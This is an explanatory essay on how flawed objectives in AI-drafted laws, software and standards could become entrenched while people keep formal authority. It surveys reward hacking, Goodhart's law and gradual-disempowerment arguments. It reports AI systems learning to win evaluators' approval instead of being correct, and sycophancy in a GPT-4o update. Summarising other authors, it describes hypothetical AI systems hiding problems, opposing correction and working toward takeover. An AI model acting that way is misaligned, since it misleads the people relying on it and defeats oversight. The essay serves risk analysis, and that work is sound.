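# How flawed AI objectives could become entrenched in laws, software and standards while people stay formally in charge

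## The scenario and the terms it needs

Governments, companies and standards bodies increasingly use AI systems to draft rules and write software. Some researchers who study long-term AI risks worry that mistakes in this output could become permanent, or nearly so, without any AI system seizing power. In this scenario, a law or program is adopted with a slightly flawed objective, and other laws and programs come to rely on it. The people with the legal right to change it then find that doing so would be too disruptive, or they stop trying. The likelihood of this depends at least as much on how institutions behave as on how AI systems behave.

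### A benefits system over twenty years

In an invented case, a mid-sized country wants to replace its hardship benefits with a system that supports people through a difficult period and helps them return to steady work. Its ministers ask an AI system to draft the statute and write the software. Officials need something they can measure, so the draft sets a target for the exit rate, which is the share of new claimants who no longer receive benefits twelve months later. That share includes both people who found jobs and people who gave up on the paperwork. Ministry lawyers and a parliamentary committee read the draft and find nothing odd in it.

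Before the reform, 60,000 of every 100,000 new claimants stopped claiming within a year, 55,000 because they found work and 5,000 because they gave up while still in need. The new software adjusts reminders, interview times and document requirements to raise the exit rate, and after two years 68,000 stop claiming within a year. The ministry announces an eight-point improvement. Of the extra 8,000 people, 2,000 have found work and 6,000 have given up, but nobody in the ministry can see this because the software does not record why people stop claiming.

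The statute also defines a "settled household" as one that has stayed off benefits for a year. Other bodies adopt the definition because it is convenient. The housing agency closes rent-support files once a household counts as settled, the health ministry funds clinics by the number of unsettled households nearby, and banks buy the data for credit checks. By year ten, nineteen other systems use the definition.

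In year eleven, a university team traces a sample of settled households and finds that many have no income. The minister accepts the finding and asks what a fix would involve. Officials would have to alter nineteen systems, reopen years of closed files, recalculate clinic budgets and run two definitions side by side for a year. The reported exit rate would also drop shortly before an election. The minister sets up a small emergency fund instead. The next two ministers get similar estimates, each a little larger than the last. By year twenty, the civil servants who built the links have retired and AI systems maintain the code. Parliament could still repeal the whole arrangement by simple majority, but no one has introduced a bill.

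Parts of this scenario already exist. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). South Africa's experience fits the scenario less well, because outsiders with no authority over an automated system won a ruling against it. The country's social security agency launched a relief grant in May 2020 with automated vetting of applicants. A think tank and a civil society movement sued, and the High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government appealed, and the dispute was still running six years after the launch.

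### How a model comes to pursue a proxy

Nobody told the AI system in the hypothetical case to wear claimants down, but it could still develop such a goal because of how developers make language models, which are AI systems that read and produce text.

Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The model learns the patterns of language and a great deal of knowledge from these examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, training by reward. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

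The weak point is the rating. Developers want answers that are true, useful and safe, and no program can compute that directly. They use what they can get: ratings from people, ratings from another model, or an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r\* the worth of the response by the developers' real aim, and r̃ the reward that training uses. A constant gap would do no harm, since the better response would still score higher. The damage comes when r̃ puts two responses in the wrong order, because training then favors the worse one. Early on, reward and quality tend to rise together. Under heavier optimization the model moves into kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the ratings, and there the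 surface features of a good answer can earn more than a good answer does.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Training had reinforced whatever won approval. A model that misled people on purpose would be a separate and worse problem.

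OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because its other test results were good. It began withdrawing the update within days, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Although the review had failed, correction was easy because one company controlled the model and still had the previous version, whereas the ministers in year eleven have no previous version to restore.

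A model that learned this way and now drafts laws will plausibly favor text that evaluators like, such as clearly defined numerical targets. Laws written without AI have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulations resemble reward functions in that they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often specify the purpose behind them only in part.

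A simulation of AI-designed tax policy shows what a target can leave out. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 simulated months, and scored the outcome by multiplying a measure of equality by average wealth. In the long run, the model's rates scored higher than the US federal income tax, a standard formula from optimal tax theory and a free market with no taxes. Inflation settled at about 8 percent, well above the level under the formula, but the score did not include inflation. The researchers reported the figure and considered it healthy compared with the free market's swings, though a central bank might disagree.

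### Definitions

A *flawed objective* is an aim that is built into a rule, program, standard or organization and differs from what its adopters would want if they saw its effects. A benefits law that is harsh because parliament wanted it to be harsh may be a bad law, but it does not have a flawed objective in this sense.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity, such as the exit rate, that people or programs pursue in place of the thing they want. Large organizations can't avoid using proxies, and most proxies work tolerably well. The exit rate would have been fine in a country where nearly everyone who stopped claiming had found a job. A proxy becomes a flawed objective once pursuing it leads to results its adopters would object to.

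An *institution* is a lasting set of rules together with the offices, staff and software that carry them out. The benefits system is an institution, and so is a technical standard with the committee that maintains it.

*Entrenchment* is a state in which people know of a flaw, or could, but nobody able to remove it is willing to take on the burden of doing so. It can end when removal gets easier or when the harm gets bad enough that someone accepts the burden. Social scientists often explain how institutions get into this state by path dependence, in which early choices or accidents keep shaping later outcomes even after the reasons for them are gone.

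*Lock-in* is entrenchment that is permanent for practical purposes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but the idea also applies to objectives. The paper models people and AI systems that defer to one another until they settle on a false belief.

*Nominal human rule* is a condition in which people hold every legal power over an institution but that power no longer affects what the institution does. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine politicians who ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. The ministers in the benefits case are partway to nominal human rule. They have formal authority, the legal right to decide, but depend on others to tell them what a decision would cost.

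### Neither a takeover nor a dictatorship

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe describes something more dramatic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews accounts in which training gives AI systems unwanted goals and they seek power to pursue them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control. It requires systems with the ability, inclination and opportunity to undermine human control. The report distinguishes it from passive loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI leads to over-reliance that undermines human control. The benefits system is a mild example of passive loss of control. Its software hides nothing and would not resist being switched off.

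One weakness of gradual scenarios is that the people in them can be oddly passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points to one in which society hands its decisions to AI systems and nobody challenges them. The benefits scenario is open to the same criticism because nobody in it goes to court, as people did in South Africa.

A ruler who uses AI to hold power poses a different danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Such a ruler wants the outcome and defends it, so removing the ruler might change it. In the benefits case, no one wants claimants in need to give up, and a new minister inherits the same estimate as the old one. Real cases may well combine the two. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks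 like”*, expects influential people who gain from AI systems that pursue proxies to oppose attempts at restraint. The banks that buy the settled-household data, for example, would have a reason to lobby for keeping it.

### The argument in six steps

Stripped of its details, the benefits case is an instance of a general argument:

1. AI systems write a large share of the laws, regulations, standards and code that institutions run on.
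2. Some of what they write carries a flawed objective.
3. Reviewers do not catch the flaw before it goes into service.
4. Other rules, programs and organizations come to depend on it, which raises the cost of changing it.
5. The people with formal authority over it do not correct it.
6. Nothing later undoes it, whether a court, a crisis, a competitor, a new government or a better tool.

All six steps must hold for the scenario to occur. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be under 2 percent.

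Those figures are only illustrations, and they concern a single flaw, but a government adopts thousands of provisions. Suppose that step one has already happened and that each of the other five holds half the time. Then one in 32 AI-written provisions would become entrenched, or 100 out of 3,200. So it can be very likely that some flaws become entrenched even if any particular one is unlikely to. How much this matters depends on which ones do, and most would probably be trivial, as most bad rules are.

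The sixth step is also ambiguous, because "nothing undoes it" can mean for thirty years or, a much stronger claim, forever. Clarke separates pressures that only delay a fix from two that could make the situation permanent. One is dependence so deep that giving up the AI systems would mean something like the collapse of society. The other is opposition to correction from the systems themselves. The strong form of this opposition, in which AI systems actively block reform, belongs to the takeover stories. Without active blocking, the case for permanence rests mostly on dependence, along with the chance that people won't notice anything is wrong because the numbers look good.

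Long duration does not prove permanence either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a collapsed civilization's failure to recover by a particular date is not enough to show that the collapse is permanent; that claim needs evidence about why recovery would stay out of reach. Similarly, the benefits system is entrenched in year twenty, but that is little evidence that it will still be entrenched in year two hundred. A prediction of a few decades of entrenchment has to show that removing the flaw will keep requiring more effort or money than the ministers of those decades are willing to commit, whereas a prediction of lock-in has to explain why every later parliament, court and crisis would also fail to remove it.

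## Who has argued for this route and who disputes it

The six-step argument draws on several authors, none of whom has defended all of it in this form. Most of them were writing about the fate of civilization, and only some of their reasoning applies to ordinary cases such as a benefits law.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave the best-known account in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he argues, can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure quickly and easily. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects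 it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve those goals, such as reducing reported crimes, and how well they can achieve goals that are harder to measure, such as preventing crime.

People would try to use this power well by giving AI systems proxies for what they want. At first they would notice when a proxy went wrong, and would improve it or add restrictions. As the arrangement grew more complex, they would need AI systems to fix the proxies too, and those systems would also be pursuing something measurable. Lawmakers might come to favor bills that only seem to help. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people really would be getting richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

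Unlike the benefits case, Christiano's story ends with the AI systems' combined pursuit of simple goals working against any large attempt at repair. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees and said people couldn't reverse the change because they would have no other options and the system could stop them. In the 2019 discussion under the post, he guessed that this stalemate might last on the order of a year before an outright AI takeover, though his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether. His account explains how people might lose control over which goals society pursues, but it offers little support for the idea that flawed laws would remain unchanged for decades.

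In the same discussion, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make the problem worse. He argued that human organizations already chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals as well. Christiano answered that he was describing a likely failure of particular methods, which try many things and do more of what works, and that AI in general need not have this weakness. Step two therefore depends on how developers train their models. OpenAI had to withdraw a model update in 2025 because it flattered users, which suggests that developers had not solved the problem by then.

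### Why people might not reverse course

Clarke described five pressures that could stop people from repairing the damage, three of which mainly cause delay. Short-term incentives can keep a bad system running. For example, a police chief may know that crime-prediction software is biased against people of color but keep it because dropping it could raise reported crime and hurt the chief's career. Companies that profit from AI can capture their regulators, and Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. People may also honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since a system's defenders can point to rising numbers while its critics may have only a vague sense of loss.

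Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the police example in a comment on Clarke's analysis. He wasn't sure people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and merely human bias. Clarke conceded the point. Some apparent flaws may therefore be trade-offs that adopters would accept.

Dependence on AI systems and opposition from them could last longer. Clarke imagines researchers arguing that electricity will make the long-term future worse. People would probably look for changes to the grid and try to refute the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go deeper, because once AI systems did most legal and medical work, societies would close most of the schools that train people to do it. As for opposition, narrow AI systems might hide problems, and more general ones might cut funding for research that threatened them or divide their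 human critics.

Clarke offers three historical precedents. Early farmers arguably lived worse than foragers, with more epidemics, more physical strain and poorer diets, but farming supported larger populations, which displaced the foragers. After some generations, farming communities had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably lost the skills to do it. Incentives, lobbying and disagreement delayed action on climate change until some damage was irreversible. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe gained from selling land to the British for guns and tools, and wars devastated the tribes that had no guns. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori.

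Shah found the New Zealand case a surprisingly good fit. He expects lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition, and gives the three delaying pressures less weight. The software in the benefits case opposes nobody, so lock-in there would have to come mostly from dependency. Of the three precedents, only farming still fits, because the Māori faced opponents with aims of their own and climate damage lasts for physical reasons. People could not abandon farming without going hungry, whereas a country that corrected its definition of a settled household would face a year or more of expensive administrative work.

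The electricity example also supports the opposite conclusion. People who can't do without a power grid still replace parts of it all the time, and Clarke expects them to respond to bad news about electricity by looking for modifications. Dependency makes a flaw permanent only when people can't remove the flaw without giving up the thing they rely on, so a government could depend completely on AI-written software and still correct a definition in it.

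The precedents are also a selective sample. Clarke calls them far from decisive and suggests searching for cases in which the same pressures did not produce lock-in. Another of Clarke's examples comes close to being such a case. US police departments used a system called CompStat to track crime and judge officers, and many officers responded by underreporting crime. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that it was really down about 40 percent. The manipulation eventually came to light, but Clarke worries that similar manipulation by AI systems would be harder to catch.

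Shah thought that while people could still prevent the failure, AI would be replacing individual workers rather than whole institutions, so institutions would remain about as easy to understand as they are now. Another commenter replied that even one replacement can make decisions much harder to understand. For example, it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

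### When institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why officials might stop correcting flaws even if no AI system resists. In their account, people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and this need has pushed them to fund schools and extend political rights. Companies need workers and customers, and even a harmful ideology needs enough surviving believers to spread it. Oil states, which rely less on taxing their citizens, tend to be less responsive to them.

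If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, officials could neglect people with far fewer consequences for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require any individual AI system to have the wrong goal, since each could follow its instructions while the institutions around it gradually stopped serving people. They also doubt that one institution would make up for another's failures. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

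Welfare claimants are a hard case for this argument. People in hardship pay little tax and have little to bargain with, so a state already needs them less than almost anyone else. If need were their main protection, we would expect their complaints to fail, but the challenge to South Africa's automated grant vetting won a ruling. Deliberate checks can therefore work for people whom the state doesn't need, at least while human judges run the courts.

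Competition could also weaken human control without anyone choosing that result. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and they sell people such cheap goods that nobody can easily prove harm in court. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones either relax their rules or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the companies down, doing so would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. The story ends in human extinction, after the companies deplete resources such as farmland and drinking water.

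Critch's stories end the same way whether managers or engineers automate their jobs first, and whether or not banks adapt. Critch calls such a sequence a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. Fixing a single AI system or company might not stop it, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure behind it. The stories are less clear about why software that served a company's shareholders would keep expanding production after they had stopped benefiting. Perhaps each board, afraid of falling behind, would keep telling its software to consult the board less often. A benefits ministry has no rival that could take its claimants, so this pressure would affect it only indirectly.

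Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds a gradual loss of skill. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises before slow, structural problems. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make crises more prominent, so governments move their experts to emergencies and leave more decisions to AI. Fewer people can then question those decisions, and goals set in 2026 stay in force after people's values have changed. The core of the model is

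C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

where C is people's capacity to challenge AI recommendations, D is the share of decisions left to AI, δ is the yearly loss from full delegation, and α is the further loss in a year when the capacity goes unused (u is 1 in such a year and 0 otherwise). Sahoo's main values are δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09. With full delegation and constant disuse, 83 percent of the capacity remains after one year and about 6 percent after fifteen.

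Sahoo reports that recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years in the main scenario, and after 8 to 50 years across three sets of parameter values. Because the decline occurs in all three, Sahoo treats it as a robust finding. But capacity can only hold steady or fall in the equation, so the model assumes the decline and estimates its speed. Real governments can raise capacity by hiring and retraining people.

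The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, but also describes those sums as about 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending. The sums and percentages can't both be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

### The case that people would push back

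Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. His main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organize better than the weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, which makes a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

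Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress it. For mundane flaws, a more convincing reply is that people need a visible target to resist. Weavers could see the looms, but the claimants who gave up don't know that the exit rate exists, and many probably blame themselves for getting the forms wrong. Even the machine breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička acknowledges. Still, outside organizations brought the South African case, so resistance may depend largely on whether such groups can find out what a system is doing.

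Jedlička accepts that path dependence and lock-in can entrench flaws, and he expects early decisions about AI to leave lasting traces in later systems. He also allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. But he thinks the gradual scenarios are too smooth, because a long quiet period could end in sudden unrest that nobody had predicted.

Carl Shulman, who has written with Finnveden and Riedel about how AI might make institutions last extremely long, raised a different doubt in the discussion of Christiano's post. He thinks partial control is unstable. In his view, people whose AI systems mostly do what they want will use them to build better ones and to undo earlier damage, such as manipulation by feeds that maximize clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo that damage, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Shah similarly expected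 people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which might solve the problem by default. Another commenter replied that AI systems with slightly wrong aims might also get the repairs wrong, unless people could check their work.

Shulman's argument is strong against the idea that a civilization could stay half in control forever. It is weaker against the idea that a single bad provision could persist, because a country can have excellent tools for fixing it and still have no minister who wants to use them before an election. But if only a few scattered rules stay stuck in a society that otherwise governs itself well, the result is harder to call a catastrophe.

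Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the assumption of rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will take decades to spread because organizations and laws adapt slowly. They expect people to stay in control through familiar methods such as audits and monitoring, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. Slow adoption would give reviewers more chances to catch flaws, but it wouldn't prevent dependency. Electricity also spread slowly, and it is Clarke's main example of something people can no longer give up. Supervision can also miss a flawed objective, as it did when the benefits ministry supervised its software closely but used the wrong number.

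### Positions on the six steps

None of these authors uses the six steps, but their arguments imply positions on them.

| Author | Steps the author defends or assumes | Steps the author disputes or does without |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One and two; later also three, five and six, as repair becomes too complex and AI systems work against it | Three and five at first, because people catch and fix early flaws |
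| Clarke | Four to six, through dependency and opposition; takes one and two from Christiano | None, but considers the evidence for six far from decisive |
| Shah | Six, if dependency or opposition sets in | Three and five, because AI could improve human reasoning |
| Kulveit and colleagues | One and four to six, as institutions come to need people less | Two, because institutions can drift even if every AI system follows instructions |
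| Critch | One, two and four to six, through competition | None |
| Sahoo | One, five and six, as people lose the ability to object | None |
| Jedlička | Four | Five and six as a general rule, because people resist and countries diverge |
| Shulman | Six, if people have already lost the power to reverse things | Five and six otherwise, because AI would help with repairs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | One in the near term; three and five, because people keep control |

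Most of the disagreement is about steps five and six. The authors argue mainly from thought experiments, historical analogies and one simulation, and none of them counts how often institutions repair flawed rules rather than leave them in place.

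## What it means for a rule or program to have a wrong objective

To count how often institutions repair flawed objectives, an analyst first has to recognize one. Statutes and programs have no minds, so the analyst has to infer their objectives from choices in the text or code, such as what is counted, where thresholds are set and what happens when nobody acts.

### Where an objective sits

Tax audits make a good test case because researchers have had unusual access to the records of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Many IRS audits check claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers that the government pays through the tax system. One target for these audits is a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no additional revenue, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines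 federal agencies for Congress.

An audit counts as a change even if the IRS closed it because the taxpayer didn't reply or didn't send enough evidence, so a low no-change rate doesn't necessarily show that the IRS is auditing the right people. If no reply arrives in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of EITC audits by mail in which up to 75 percent went against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or insufficient or the mail was undeliverable. The IRS could therefore lower its no-change rate either by catching more false claims or by auditing more people who have moved and don't receive its letters. It also uses past results to plan new audits, so GAO warned that it might keep selecting the kinds of people who don't reply.

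Thresholds can matter as much as definitions. Black and colleagues used IRS data from 2010 to 2014 to train models that pick returns for audit. In simulations, audits chosen by the estimated chance of an underpayment above $200 found about $3.6 billion. The same number of audits chosen by the estimated size of the underpayment found about $10 billion and fell more on richer taxpayers. A yes-or-no threshold treats a $250 slip the same as a $250,000 evasion. Other thresholds gave similar results, so the problem was using a yes-or-no threshold, whatever the amount.

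A program's objective can also depend on what nobody measures. The researchers could estimate what an audit cost the IRS but not what it cost the taxpayer, who may be waiting for a refund to pay the rent. A program that considers only the agency's costs when selecting audits in effect treats the taxpayer's costs as zero.

### Money recovered per hour

Suppose a tax office asks an AI system for a program that maximizes the money recovered per hour of audit work. A simple error by a poor filer takes one hour to settle by letter and yields 600. Complex evasion by a rich filer takes 100 hours of interviews and yields 40,000, or 400 an hour. The office has 10,000 audit hours a year and used to split them evenly between the two groups, but the program assigns all of them to poor filers.

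| | Even split | Poor filers only |
|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| Money recovered | 5 million | 6 million |
| Money recovered per hour | 500 | 600 |
| Later tax paid because of the audits (not reported) | 6 million | 0 |
| Total revenue (not reported) | 11 million | 6 million |

Every figure that the office reports has improved, while total revenue has fallen by almost half. The two unreported rows are based on research into what people do after an audit. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that an extra dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Much of the money came later, because audited people paid more tax in the following years. Boning and colleagues estimate that this deterrence effect brings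 in at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. They studied in-person audits, and letters may work differently. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, whereas audits by mail sometimes reduce it. The table assumes that deterrence brings in three times the initial audit revenue for the complex audits and nothing for the letters.

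If letters deterred people as well as interviews do, an hour of simple audits would be worth 2,400 and an hour of complex ones 1,600, and the program's target would be correct on revenue grounds. The office doesn't record how well letters deter people compared with interviews, so its records can't show whether the target is flawed on those grounds.

Black and colleagues studied a real version of this problem using a simulated audit budget of $125 million. When they selected audits by return on investment, nearly all were of lower-income taxpayers, partly because an audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. This approach also recovered at least five times as much immediate revenue as picking the highest-scoring returns regardless of cost, which gives an agency with little money a good reason to adopt it. The invented figures are less realistic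 for the very rich. GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2022) reports that audits of the lowest-income taxpayers produced more additional tax per hour than audits of any other group except the highest-income taxpayers.

### How a measure and a goal come apart

The tax office's problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

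*Regressional Goodhart* comes from ordinary error in the measure. In the simplest model, M = G + ε, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ε is random error with an average of zero. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the goal for a given score m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_ε)

where μ is the average of G and the σ² terms are the variances of the goal and the error. Suppose that a tax office scores returns by estimated underpayment, the true average is 1,000, and the two variances are equal. Returns with a score of 9,000 will then turn out to be worth 5,000 on average. They are still the best ones to audit, and the office can correct its forecasts with the same formula. The problem gets worse when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors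 are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top cases can go with lower true values. An office in that position might spend its time on returns where someone had typed two extra zeros.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a measure works in the usual range but not far outside it. For example, permit offices that decide in 20 days may be better run than those that take 40. But if a ministry rewards the fastest office in the country, the winner may be one that decides in one day because nobody there reads the applications. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

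In *causal Goodhart*, an intervention changes the measure without advancing the goal. The benefits software did this when it adjusted document requirements. Leaving benefits had been a good sign that a person had found work, but making people leave did not get them jobs.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, people manipulate a measure to serve their own goals. Some New York police officers, for example, underreported crime to look good under CompStat. The IRS keeps its audit selection rules confidential to keep taxpayers from adjusting their returns to avoid an audit, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find a flaw in the rules.

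Regressional Goodhart is the only one of the four that is easy to measure before a rule takes effect, for instance by auditing a random sample of returns. The others tend to appear once people or programs start optimizing for the measure, which helps explain why lawyers and a parliamentary committee could read the benefits draft and find nothing odd.

### Why nobody writes a complete specification

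A more careful drafter would avoid only some of these failures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that developers specify for an AI system to a contract. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee every case, writing everything down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Developers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

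Human contracts leave out terms, but they still work because courts and customs supply what is missing. The IRS default for unanswered letters has a similar gap. It makes sense for someone who is avoiding the question but not for someone who never got the letter. A caseworker with some discretion could make an exception, but a program will apply the default unless someone has written the exception into it. Taxpayers can appeal, but a person who doesn't know about the audit is unlikely to.

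Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, and a parliament could sensibly adopt a rough exit rate if it meant to replace it after three years. Entrenchment would make such a choice a mistake, because the planned revision would not happen.

### Whose purpose an AI-drafted law carries

Calling an objective flawed means comparing it with what somebody wanted, and when an AI drafts a law, it may be unclear who that somebody is. In November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire act the council had passed. He had given it a 49-word prompt and hadn't told the other members where the text came from.

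Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, use the case to separate three kinds of intention: to make a law at all (*type intention*), to produce this particular text (*token intention*), and to change how people behave (*causal intention*). Rosário wanted to make a law and had a result in mind, but no person chose the wording. This is a difficulty for legal philosophers such as Joseph Raz, who hold that interpreting legislation means looking for what its makers intended.

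Rabanos and Spaić conclude that law doesn't need an author with intentions. They imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules and decides to live by it. The tribe later learns that a thousand cats walking on typewriters produced the text and a person copied out the parts that made sense. On their account, a text can be law because a community uses it as law. The test for a flawed objective similarly depends on a rule's adopters, not its author, so the tribe could discover a flawed objective in its book even though the cats had no objective.

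The adopters' intentions may still be unclear. The legal theorist Francesca Poggi, whom Rabanos and Spaić discuss, argues that legislators share an intention to approve a text but not an intention to give it a particular meaning. Most of Porto Alegre's 35 council members may never have thought about a given clause, and if shown its effects, they might disagree about whether they had wanted those effects. Reviewers can ask a human drafter why the period is twelve months and not six, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the text.

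### Four kinds of fault

People often use words such as "error" and "bias" for any bad result from an AI system. These words cover different faults, and each requires different evidence to establish.

| Kind of fault | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A lawyer's filing cites cases that ChatGPT made up | Looking up the cases |
| Bias | A program burdens one group more than relevant differences justify | Comparing results between groups |
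| Disputed value | A tax office puts revenue ahead of auditing rich and poor evenly | Nothing factual; people who know all the effects still disagree |
| Flawed objective | The exit rate counts people who gave up as successes | Showing the adopters what the rule does |

The no-change rate looks like a flawed objective. When GAO pointed out that the rate counted unanswered letters as successful audits, the IRS agreed to calculate it without them. That agreement is fairly good evidence of what the agency wanted, even though it doesn't show that the IRS made the change.

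Racial disparities in audits are harder to classify. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, and estimated each taxpayer's race from names and neighborhoods. It found that the IRS, which doesn't record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit came from a decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The claimants who underreported the most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Simulated audits that targeted all unpaid tax selected Black claimants at lower rates than others and found more unpaid tax, but each audit cost more.

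The racial disparity is a sign of bias, and its main source is an objective. Whether that objective is flawed depends on which of the policy's adopters one asks. Federal law requires agencies to report improper payments, and about 32 percent of EITC payments were improper in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. An official who thinks the government should guard its payments especially closely might regret the disparity and still keep the policy, which makes the case a dispute about values. The objective is flawed for an official who had assumed that the policy caught the worst offenders.

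A stricter test would not remove this problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that economic theory offers no coherent measure of social welfare based only on individuals' own preferences, so any collective choice will conflict with someone's values. If such a conflict were enough to make an objective flawed, every law would have a flawed objective.

### When many governments use the same models

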